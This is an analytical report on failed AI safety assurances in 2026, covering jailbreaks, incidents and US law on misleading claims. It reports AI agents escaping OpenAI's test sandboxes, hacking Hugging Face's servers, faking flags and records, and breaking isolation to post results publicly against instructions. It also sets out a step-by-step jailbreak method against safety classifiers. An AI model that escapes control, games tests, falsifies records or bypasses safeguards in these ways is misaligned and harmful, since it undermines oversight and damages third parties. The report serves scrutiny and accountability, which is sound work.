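The government published little about its reasons. CNAS quoted the administration as saying that the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner". In an interview by Sy and Hudgins for PBS, Amrith Ramkumar of *The Wall Street Journal* said that national security and cybersecurity experts inside the government had become alarmed about potential harm. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and had dismissed the problem as isolated. The source said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had instead moved to fix the problem or pause access.

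Officials also answered the argument about weaker models. One told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats, because they did not reach the level that Mythos had set. On this view, the concern was how capable the model behind the safeguards was, not how harmful the report's examples were.

This argument is stronger than Anthropic acknowledged in its replies. Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, which other models could also find. Anthropic's comparison shows that the reported results were ordinary, but it doesn't rule out the technique producing results that other models couldn't match. Testing that would require asking Fable 5 to "fix this code" on software with a hidden flaw that only a Mythos-class model could detect. If Fable 5 repaired the flaw, an attacker could compare the code before and after to learn where it was. Anthropic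 itself notes that people can sometimes build exploits from a security patch. It stated on June 30 that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but described no such test.

Amazon's role also lends the report some weight, since the company is a major investor in Anthropic and stood to lose from a shutdown. It is less clear what the other five companies told officials. CNAS wrote that researchers at several companies had reportedly jailbroken the model, while Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

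The government's motives were also open to doubt. The Defense Department had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Senator Mark Warner said that the administration's hostility toward Anthropic raised "serious questions" about whether objective security concerns were driving the decision. Both security concerns and hostility may have contributed to the order, but the published record doesn't show how much each did.

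### Whether anyone could have met the standard

Anthropic objected most strongly to the standard it thought the government was applying. It argued that if one narrow potential jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything new. Taken literally, that standard would require unbreakable safeguards, and theoretical work gives good reason to think a generally useful system can't have them.

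CNAS made the same point from a practical angle. A classifier learns the boundary between harmful and harmless requests from examples, and it never gets that boundary exactly right. In February 2026 UK AISI published a method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which finds the errors even when an attacker can see only whether a request gets through:

1. The attacker starts with a batch of harmful requests that the system always blocks.
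2. The attacker scrambles the text at random until some of the requests get through. The share that get through serves as a score.
3. The attacker tries out additional text, keeps whatever raises the score, and gradually removes the scrambling.
4. Eventually the added text works on the original, readable requests, and often on others too.

The first step alone gives the attacker no information, because a request that nearly gets through looks the same as one that doesn't come close. The scrambling turns these identical refusals into something the attacker can measure and improve. A search like this also produces many blocked requests, which a developer can notice if it monitors accounts. Anthropic relied partly on that monitoring and began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to support it.

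The government's source described a lesser demand to Axios, that Anthropic fix the problem or pause access while working on it. A developer can do that without perfect safeguards. Anthropic produced a fix in less than three weeks, though it might have objected that a company can't respond properly to a threat that officials won't describe.

### The repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. On June 30 it said that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. Both claims come from Anthropic alone. The figure covers only "the specific technique", not other ways of asking for the same help.

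Customers could read how well the new classifier worked against one attack. Anthropic acknowledged that it would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that she had predicted this effect on harmless requests, since coding and debugging are "the daily work of defense". She added that most of the organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions.

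When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic had said that Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. Unless that model's own safeguards intervene, an attacker who repeats Amazon's experiment may get much the same result. The classifier is therefore useful mainly if the technique could have given attackers access to Fable 5's more advanced skills, a possibility Anthropic had played down.

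Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, had tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Support from the department that had issued the order would be valuable, but the wording is Anthropic's, and the company quoted no CAISI report or measurement. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, its view is hard to reconcile with the decision to shut the model down.

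The government's decision to lift the controls doesn't settle who was right. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision and said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and had strong commercial reasons to end the dispute whatever it thought of the evidence.

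### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and they had no agreed way to measure its severity. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

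The scale's five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a provisional level. The last column of the table applies Anthropic's descriptions to the Amazon finding, which Anthropic did not score in its draft.

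| Axis | Low score | High score | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Speeds up experts' work considerably, with severe consequences if misused | Zero on Anthropic's account, unknown on the government's |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets and types of attack | Above zero, since it worked on several flaws |
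| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | A very short prompt, but several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Either end of the axis |

The draft needs more work because the technique could score zero for discoverability, since Amazon reported it privately, or the maximum, since anyone with broken code might type "fix this code".

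Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero there ends the assessment at CJS-0, however broad or easy the jailbreak is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw just before then would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same discovery today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. As IT Brief New Zealand put it, the "shifting baseline" matters when judging whether a jailbreak creates a new risk.

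This makes sense if the aim is to measure what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing options. But it also means a jailbreak is rated less severe whenever a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, even if the total danger to the public has gone up.

Anthropic also has an obvious interest in the result. If its comparison with weaker models is right, the jailbreak that got Fable 5 shut down would get the lowest rating on Anthropic's own scale. The draft includes one protection against self-serving scores, a rule that assessors can raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it, for example, if a jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes more dangerous when combined with another. The rule doesn't help much if the developer chooses the weaker models used for comparison, since that choice can itself produce the lowest rating.

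Four days before Anthropic announced its axes, CNAS had proposed its own four-part assessment, which also treated capabilities already available elsewhere as less dangerous, so the principle isn't just Anthropic's convenient invention. But CNAS wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each jailbreak and judge its severity. It also proposed scoring depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for one question, a longer conversation or an extended task with tools. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth, although depth was the main difference between UK AISI's partial success against Fable 5 and a complete one.

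Anthropic invited criticism of the draft and opened a channel for outsiders to report cyber jailbreaks. AI Frontiers noted that the channel offers no payment, and that Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks is much more closed. It attributed the difference in openness to outside pressure after the shutdown rather than to the relative dangers of the two kinds of jailbreak.

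On November 10, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system for jailbreaks based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four. The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, so the proposal has wider backing, but developers are still writing the standard by which others will judge their failures.

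### Different treatment for a broader jailbreak

On June 30 Anthropic wrote that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and FAR.AI found none in July with the fixed attacks described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. In April, UK AISI had found a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5, yet OpenAI released the model and no export order followed. A broader jailbreak therefore had milder consequences than a narrower one. Officials might explain this by Mythos's greater capability, and critics by the government's quarrel with Anthropic. With only one shutdown to study, nobody can tell the two explanations apart or say how often a disputed jailbreak will lead to another shutdown.

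The dispute shows that candid warnings at launch don't always protect a developer when someone breaks its safeguards. Anthropic warned on the first day that it probably couldn't prevent every universal jailbreak. Three days later, it lost the right to offer the model freely because of a jailbreak that, by every published account, was not universal.

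## Safety assurances that failed in use

Amazon's researchers were trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Other assurances have failed without an attacker, when an ordinary user asked an ordinary question or a developer tested its own model. In the best-documented case of 2026, AI agents (models that work through long tasks with software tools) got out of OpenAI's test environment and broke into another company's servers.

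### The attack on Hugging Face

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026. The model had cheated on METR's tests more often than any other public model tested with the same setup. METR (2026) was nonetheless reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported such misbehaviour, partly through "extensive monitoring of internal deployments". It added that an ordinary pre-release test could not validate this monitoring, because doing so would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

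OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9. OpenAI wrote in the system card, among its six most important points, that Sol and the smaller model Terra had been "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" in testing.

At the time, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The model proves the attack worked by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to be isolated from the internet and from each other. They could install software only through Artifactory, a package store OpenAI hosted internally. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from the technical report OpenAI published the same day, August 26.

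| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | One left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file | No recorded response |
| May 26 | Reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator rights in Artifactory | Staff traced an alert to the test, and the on-call team advised that it need not stop |
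| July 4–7 | Overloaded Artifactory until it went down | Took it offline, revoked credentials, and resumed cyber tests |
| July 8–9 | Set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | Released GPT-5.6 |
| July 10–13 | Found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and ran code on dozens of its servers | Did not detect the attack |
| July 13–19 | Gained full administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated an alert on July 19 |

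KQED reported that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. According to Willison, Hugging Face still didn't know which model was responsible when it disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI linked the attack to its own model on July 20 and announced this the next day, 55 days after its agents had first reached the internet without permission.

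Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks because the flaw they were supposed to exploit couldn't be exploited. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about that scorer, according to METR. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how flags were obtained.

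In its July 9 system card, OpenAI wrote that ExploitGym counted a success only when a judge confirmed that the model had used the intended flaw. OpenAI may have scored the published results with a different program from the one used in the July runs. If it used the same program, the card misdescribed the test, and a model could have earned credit for cheating.

#### Which statements failed

OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal use of its coding agents. But it didn't run those monitors on these evaluations, in which it had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. METR's description was therefore accurate but incomplete, and monitoring was missing where a failure was most dangerous.

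Read literally, the claim about Sol's abilities is also consistent with what happened. An unreleased research model led the attack. Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied private test data into a public dataset, which is much less than planning a whole attack. OpenAI's summary also didn't define a "hardened" target, so Hugging Face might not have qualified. But the claim covered only the models on sale, and a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had no model capable of such an attack.

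OpenAI (2026) said it ran its tests in "a highly isolated environment" in its first disclosure, the same post in which it explained how the models had left that environment. It still described the environment as secure in a heading of its August technical report. Both descriptions are best read as statements of what OpenAI intended, because by the time the July tests began, agents had already reached the internet from its sandboxes and taken control of the package store.

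On July 28, OpenAI wrote in an update that it had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face compromise. A month later it described how the agents had taken over a research cluster inside OpenAI. The July statement may have referred only to outside companies, or OpenAI may not yet have understood how far the agents had got.

#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI quarantined the research model and paused some training. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

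OpenAI also reported that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make these monitors better at recognising this sort of behaviour, so the result is encouraging but weaker than it sounds. METR found that the agents had researched ways to falsify their own records, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small successful fakes.

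METR's report is the best outside check on OpenAI's account, but OpenAI set the report's scope, which excluded the takeover of OpenAI's own systems, the company's handling of the warnings and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR said that, except where noted, no redaction had removed anything important to its conclusions.

### Two cases in which monitoring worked

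On July 20, the day OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, it published the post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) about a different episode. This one involved an internal model built to work unattended for very long periods. OpenAI had told the model to post some results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted the results publicly.

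OpenAI was monitoring this deployment and noticed this and other misbehaviour. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can halt a session. When OpenAI replayed some of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity, including a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to stop, if it hadn't timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access.

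This supports the claim that METR had found reassuring. Where OpenAI monitored its models' internal use, it caught problems and acted on them. But the evidence comes only from OpenAI, which did not say how many incidents there were. The public learned of the pause weeks after it had ended. OpenAI also wrote that it had seen no "serious circumvention of safeguards" since restoring access, which may well be true of this model but seemed odd a day later.

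UK AISI also had a failure that month, while testing models from OpenAI and another developer on simulated networks with internet access deliberately switched on. Models acted outside the simulation in 19 recorded events, two of which involved Sol. OpenAI (2026) reports that UK AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the test began, and that the institute contained the activity within about an hour.

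The same post describes a much simpler failure at Irregular, a security firm that tests OpenAI's models. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. One model then broke into a real website whose address happened to match the fictional target's. Because the model was already online, better defences against ingenious escapes would not have prevented the break-in.

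### Responses to people in distress

In August 2025, OpenAI said that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, the previous default model in ChatGPT. In October, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online harms, reported that GPT-5 gave more harmful answers than GPT-4o. It had sent both models the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drug abuse, and judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful (53%), compared with 52 of GPT-4o's (43%).

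A difference of 11 answers is not strong evidence that GPT-5 was worse. If both models were equally likely to fail and every answer was independent, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in six. But the result does not support the claim that GPT-5 was better, and giving harmful answers to about half the prompts is a poor result for either model.

OpenAI replied that the test didn't reflect improvements it had made in early October. It also objected that the group had used the interface for software developers, which lacks some of ChatGPT's protections.

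On October 27, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced responses that "fall short of our desired behavior" by 65–80%. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the model update to October 3. According to the addendum, OpenAI had said at GPT-5's launch that it was still working on better tests in this area.

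OpenAI also gave some of the scores before and after the update, which The Decoder reported:

| Kind of conversation | Acceptable before | Acceptable after | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | 27% | 92% | 89% |
| Suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% |
| Emotional dependency | 50% | 97% | 94% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. None of its figures lies between 65% and 80%, so the headline range must come from a different measurement. The improvement was smallest for suicide, where 9% of test answers still fell short.

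OpenAI also had outside experts compare more than 1,800 answers, and on average they found 39–52% fewer problems in GPT-5's answers than in GPT-4o's. Both this result and the campaign group's could be right, because the comparisons used different versions of GPT-5, different prompts and different definitions of a bad answer. "Desired behavior" was OpenAI's own standard, and an answer could meet it and still look harmful to a campaigner.

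Safety gains did not always carry over to later models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card includes results on deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm, with the safeguards around the model switched off. GPT-5.4 gave unacceptable answers 1.3% of the time, GPT-5.5 8.3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. A newer model can therefore do several times worse than its predecessor on the same test, though these figures aren't comparable with the ones from October 2025. Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, alleging that the company had concealed serious risks of ChatGPT (Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026)).

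### Sexualised images from Grok

At the start of 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make women and children in photographs appear nearly naked. Many did this publicly by replying to a picture on the social network X and asking Grok's account to edit it. On January 9, xAI limited the account's image tools to paying subscribers. On January 14, X announced "technological measures" to stop the account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The restriction was to apply to everyone, including subscribers.

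In the days after the announcement, nine Reuters reporters asked Grok to sexualise clothed photographs of themselves and each other, in many cases telling it that the person pictured had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In a second round of tests at the end of January, it did so for 29 of 43.

The success rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts this could easily be chance. Reuters also found that Grok's public account was no longer producing images in the large numbers seen earlier. The announcement may therefore have been true, since it concerned "the Grok account" and the reporters got their images from the Grok chatbot, which people use privately.

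Few readers would have noticed that distinction, and it made little difference to the person in the photograph. The restriction helped by stopping strangers from posting the results directly beneath a woman's own picture, but it mainly removed the most visible part of the abuse. xAI did not address Reuters' detailed questions about the results.

### Voting information

Before the 2024 US elections, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would direct people with procedural questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials. Anthropic said that Claude would offer US users who asked about voting a link to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service. Neither company promised that its chatbot's own answers would be correct.

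NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the November midterms. In October, 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, including about one in ten from ChatGPT, one in four from Microsoft's Copilot, and one in three from Claude.

Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. This is plausible, since a safeguard such as a link in Anthropic's own chat window would not reach someone using Claude through another company's software. But the nonprofit said it got similar results on the website, which suggests that the interface explains little of Claude's error rate. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers.

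Outsiders can check this kind of failure much more easily than most, because a registration deadline is either right or wrong and testers can score it without an expert panel or the developer's help.

### How developers responded

| Case | Who found the failure | The developer's explanation | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Tests ran without the safeguards used in products | Public report, research model quarantined, wider monitoring |
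| Long-running model | OpenAI | Existing tests had missed the behaviour | Access paused, then restored with new safeguards |
| Distress | A campaign group | Old version, developer interface | ChatGPT updated, new figures published |
| Grok | Users, then reporters | No detailed answer | Limits on the public account |
| Voting | A nonprofit | Anthropic: some safeguards possibly inactive | Microsoft reported better answers |

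In all of the cases that outsiders found, the safeguards covered one way of using the model and the failure happened in another. OpenAI protected its products but not its tests, xAI restricted an account but not the chatbot, and two developers pointed out that testers had used the developer interface. That last reply is fair when the assurance covered only the consumer product, but it is less reassuring for the many people who use these models through other companies' apps, which are built on the developer interface.

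None of these developers openly changed a definition, unlike Anthropic, which arguably did so when it said the early tricks against Fable 5 were not real jailbreaks. But limiting an assurance to one interface after a failure has much the same effect, because the developer keeps the claim by narrowing what it covers.

OpenAI's corrections to its July 21 disclosure were the clearest. The company first wrote that a "pre-release model" took part in the attack. A week later, it added a dated note explaining that the model was a research prototype never meant for release, and left the original wording below for comparison. The correction was prompt and easy to find, but OpenAI also had good reason to make it, since it reassured customers about the next product.

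OpenAI added a passage about automated attacks to the GPT-5.6 system card and dated it August 3, so readers can see what is new. But in late August the introduction still included the statement that Sol was unable to carry out attacks, without mentioning that Sol agents had since taken part in one. Someone who read only the introduction could still come away with the old impression.

Fixes that developers don't announce are the hardest to study. The most likely example is the unexplained rise in GPT-5.5's score for resisting hidden instructions, which outsiders could spot only because OpenAI had published both scores.

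### Which failures come to light

Hugging Face's security team noticed the break-in, and Grok's pictures appeared in public, but a harmful answer to a suicidal person usually appears in a private conversation. The campaign group, the reporters and the nonprofit therefore all had to write their own prompts. Because their failure rates come from those prompts, they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users get harmful answers.

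OpenAI appears in these cases more than any other company, but this doesn't establish that its models are less safe. It has very many users and published a detailed report about its worst incident. A developer that investigated or disclosed less would look safer. The Decoder reported that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users, escaped from tests or faked results. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI alone admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts probably use different definitions, but the public record is clearly missing many incidents.

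Developers also rarely publish how often people use their systems. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI forecast that about 0.02% of Sol's replies in ChatGPT would break its rules on mental health, down from 0.03% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI called the forecast imperfect, but such a figure is more useful than a score on hard examples because it estimates what happens in normal use. Readers can't work out the number of violations without knowing how many replies Sol gives, since the same rate would mean 200 violations in a million replies and 200,000 in a billion.

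Safeguards that work leave even less evidence. Someone who gives up after a refusal doesn't report it, and a developer can't tell from its logs which blocked requests would have led to harm. If OpenAI is right about its monitors, running them during the July tests would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in. Hugging Face would then have had nothing to disclose, and the public might never have learned that the agents had got out.

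## The law on false and misleading assurances

A developer's assurance can turn out to be wrong without the developer having broken the law. Under most applicable rules, liability depends on how ordinary readers understood the statement and what evidence the developer had when publishing it. No US statute covers AI safety claims in general, so lawyers mostly rely on advertising, contract and securities law. California and New York have added narrower rules for the most extreme risks.

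### Deception under section 5

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce it. In a policy statement that still guides the agency, the FTC (1983) set out three requirements for deception:

1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
2. Those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
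3. The matter is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was misled. But it usually can't fine a company for a first violation. It typically obtains an order to stop, and the company pays penalties if it breaks the order.

The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression, looking at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". A company is therefore responsible for what it implies as well as what it states. If reasonable readers could take a sentence in two ways and one is false, the company is liable for the false one, even if only a significant minority would read it that way. This is a problem for absence claims, because readers may take "found none" to mean "there are none".

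Omissions are harder to challenge. A company doesn't have to publish everything a customer might want to know, but it must disclose enough to keep its other statements from misleading people. A developer that never mentions jailbreaks therefore takes fairly little legal risk. The developer in the invented case of the eight chemistry testers took a much greater risk when it announced that nobody had found a universal jailbreak but left out the method that worked on 31 of 50 tasks.

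A full account in the system card may not cure a false public assurance. The FTC warns that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline, and that telling the truth later doesn't undo a deceptive first contact. A system card is an extreme case of fine print. However, the FTC judges claims aimed at a particular group by what that group knows. A security engineer choosing a model for a company might reasonably be expected to open the card, unlike a parent choosing a homework helper.

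Materiality is seldom an obstacle. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and also claims that significantly involve health or safety.

### Evidence before the claim

A company can violate section 5 with a true statement. The FTC's policy on substantiation requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for any objective claim before they publish it. The rule comes from a 1972 decision about the drug company Pfizer. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review article, explains that the rule applies whether or not the product performs as advertised. A developer that advertises, based on a guess, that its filters block 95% of attacks violates the rule even if the figure turns out to be right.

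How much evidence a company needs depends on what lawyers call the Pfizer factors:

- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of obtaining the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

Most of these factors point to a demanding standard for claims about safeguards against weapons or cyberattacks. A false claim could have terrible consequences, and red-teaming costs little compared with training a leading model. The last factor may matter most. Specialists have long recommended adaptive attacks, so a developer that tested its safeguards only against a list of old jailbreaks might lack a reasonable basis for calling them "robust".

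The FTC has generally required "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for claims about health, safety or effectiveness. It described this standard in a statement on homeopathic drugs, and it's not obvious that resistance to jailbreaks is "safety" in the same sense. The standard fits more naturally when a developer says that a chatbot is safe for people in distress.

An advertiser that cites evidence for a claim must have at least that evidence. If it writes "tests prove," it must have tests that prove the point, and if it writes "1,000 hours of testing," the testing must have run for at least 1,000 hours.

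Evidence gathered after a company makes a claim can't make up for evidence it lacked at the time. The FTC may consider later evidence when deciding whether to sue, whether the earlier evidence was good enough, or how broad an order should be, and it says that suing over a claim since proved true is often inappropriate. AI developers have an extra difficulty because their products keep changing. Tests on the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol are evidence about the August version only to the extent that the two behave alike.

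### Puffery and opinion

The FTC generally doesn't pursue obvious exaggerations that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. Courts apply similar rules in private suits and tend to treat a statement as puffery if it is too general to measure.

A claim that would otherwise be puffery can lose that protection because of its context. One company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and argued that this was puffery. The FTC disagreed, because the phrase appeared among grossly exaggerated claims and made them more credible. By the same reasoning, "our most robust safety stack to date" might be puffery on a billboard but a factual claim next to a chart of attack success rates.

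Adding "we believe" to an assurance gives limited protection. The FTC can act on an opinion if the speaker doesn't honestly hold it, if it misrepresents the speaker's grounds for it, or if listeners would reasonably take it as an implied statement of fact.

### Suits by customers, competitors and investors

Every state has a consumer protection statute, and most allow private suits. Section 349 of the New York General Business Law, *Unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts and practices unlawful* (2026), banned only deceptive acts until an amendment took effect on February 17, 2026. Individuals can sue over deceptive acts for their actual losses or $50, whichever is greater, and a court may triple the damages if the violation was willful, according to BillTrack50. They must show that the deception caused their injury, but not that they relied on the statement. A separate section of the same law,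 *False advertising* (2025), covers advertising that is "misleading in a material respect".

California's unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General cites it as one of two statutes on the cover of the November 2026 complaint against OpenAI. Private plaintiffs can sue under it only if they lost money or property, and they can get their money back but not damages. They also have to prove that an advertising claim was false or misleading. Only public authorities can demand the evidence behind a claim, so a customer who suspects that nobody tested a safeguard can't win by pointing to the lack of tests.

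Competitors can sue under the federal Lanham Act if false advertising has hurt their business. A rival is probably the private party most likely to challenge a phrase like "industry-leading safeguards", and it has the expertise to test the claim. But it would first have to persuade a court that the phrase is specific enough to be false.

#### Misrepresentation

A plaintiff suing for fraudulent misrepresentation must show that the developer made a false statement of material fact and either knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The plaintiff must also have justifiably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. For negligent misrepresentation, carelessness in obtaining or passing on the information is enough. Courts usually limit negligence claims over purely financial losses to the people the information was meant for, but they are more willing to compensate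 physical injuries.

Reliance is the main obstacle in both. A company that chose a model because of a figure in the launch post, and kept the email saying so, could probably show reliance, but most users never read the launch post. The victims of a jailbroken model are in an even worse position. If an attacker uses the model to shut down a hospital, the people harmed may never have heard of the developer. They would need another kind of claim, such as ordinary negligence.

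The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US case law, includes a stricter rule for sellers who misdescribe a product to the public. A consumer physically injured by relying on the description can recover damages even if the seller was neither dishonest nor careless. The rule covers "chattels", meaning movable goods, and it is doubtful whether a chatbot on a website counts as one.

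#### Warranty and disclaimers

Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, a seller creates an express warranty by stating a fact or making a promise about the goods that becomes part of the bargain. The seller needn't use the word "warranty" or intend to give one, but mere praise or opinion doesn't count.

Terms of use usually disclaim warranties, as OpenAI's 2024 terms did with an "as is" clause. Under the Code, a specific express warranty overrides a general disclaimer if the two can't reasonably be read as consistent. A buyer who can prove that the seller promised the filter blocks 95% of attacks therefore has a reasonable argument against the "as is" clause.

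The buyer faces other difficulties. Business contracts often state that they contain the whole agreement, which can exclude anything in a launch post. The Code applies to goods, so it may not cover a model that runs on the developer's computers, which looks more like a service. A cap on liability, such as the one in OpenAI's terms, may still apply even if the disclaimer fails. These clauses give developers much less protection against the FTC, which warns that routine disclaimers may not cure a deceptive message.

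#### Securities fraud

Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, lets investors sue if a company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement of material fact and they lost money when the truth came out. A company can be liable for a half-truth, but not for silence alone. When shares trade on an efficient market, courts presume that the price reflected the false statement, so investors don't need to have read it. Shareholders may therefore be able to sue over a launch post more easily than the customers it was written for.

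Companies that offer shares to the public face a stricter rule. Buyers can sue the company over a material falsehood in its registration statement without proving that it knew of the falsehood or was reckless. Anthropic's preparations to sell shares therefore increased the legal risk of any careless safety claim included in the filing.

| Legal route | Who may sue | Developer's state of mind | Reliance | Main remedy |
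|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 | FTC | Irrelevant | Not needed | Order to stop |
| New York section 349 | Attorney general, injured individuals | Irrelevant, though willfulness can triple damages | Not needed | Injunction, damages |
| California unfair competition law | Public prosecutors, people who lost money or property | Usually irrelevant | Usually needed in private suits over deception | Injunction, repayment, penalties for the state |
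| Lanham Act | Competitors | Usually irrelevant | By customers | Injunction, damages |
| Negligent misrepresentation | People who relied on the statement | Careless | Needed | Damages |
| Fraud | People who relied on the statement | Knowing or reckless | Needed | Damages, sometimes punitive |
| Express warranty | Buyers | Irrelevant | States differ | Damages, often capped |
| Rule 10b-5 | Investors, securities regulator | Knowing or reckless in private suits | Often presumed | Investment losses, penalties for the regulator |

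### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53* (2025). The act bans a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risks its frontier models pose or how it manages them. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework", the document that explains how it manages those risks.

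The definitions narrow the ban considerably. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve at least one of these:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
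- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

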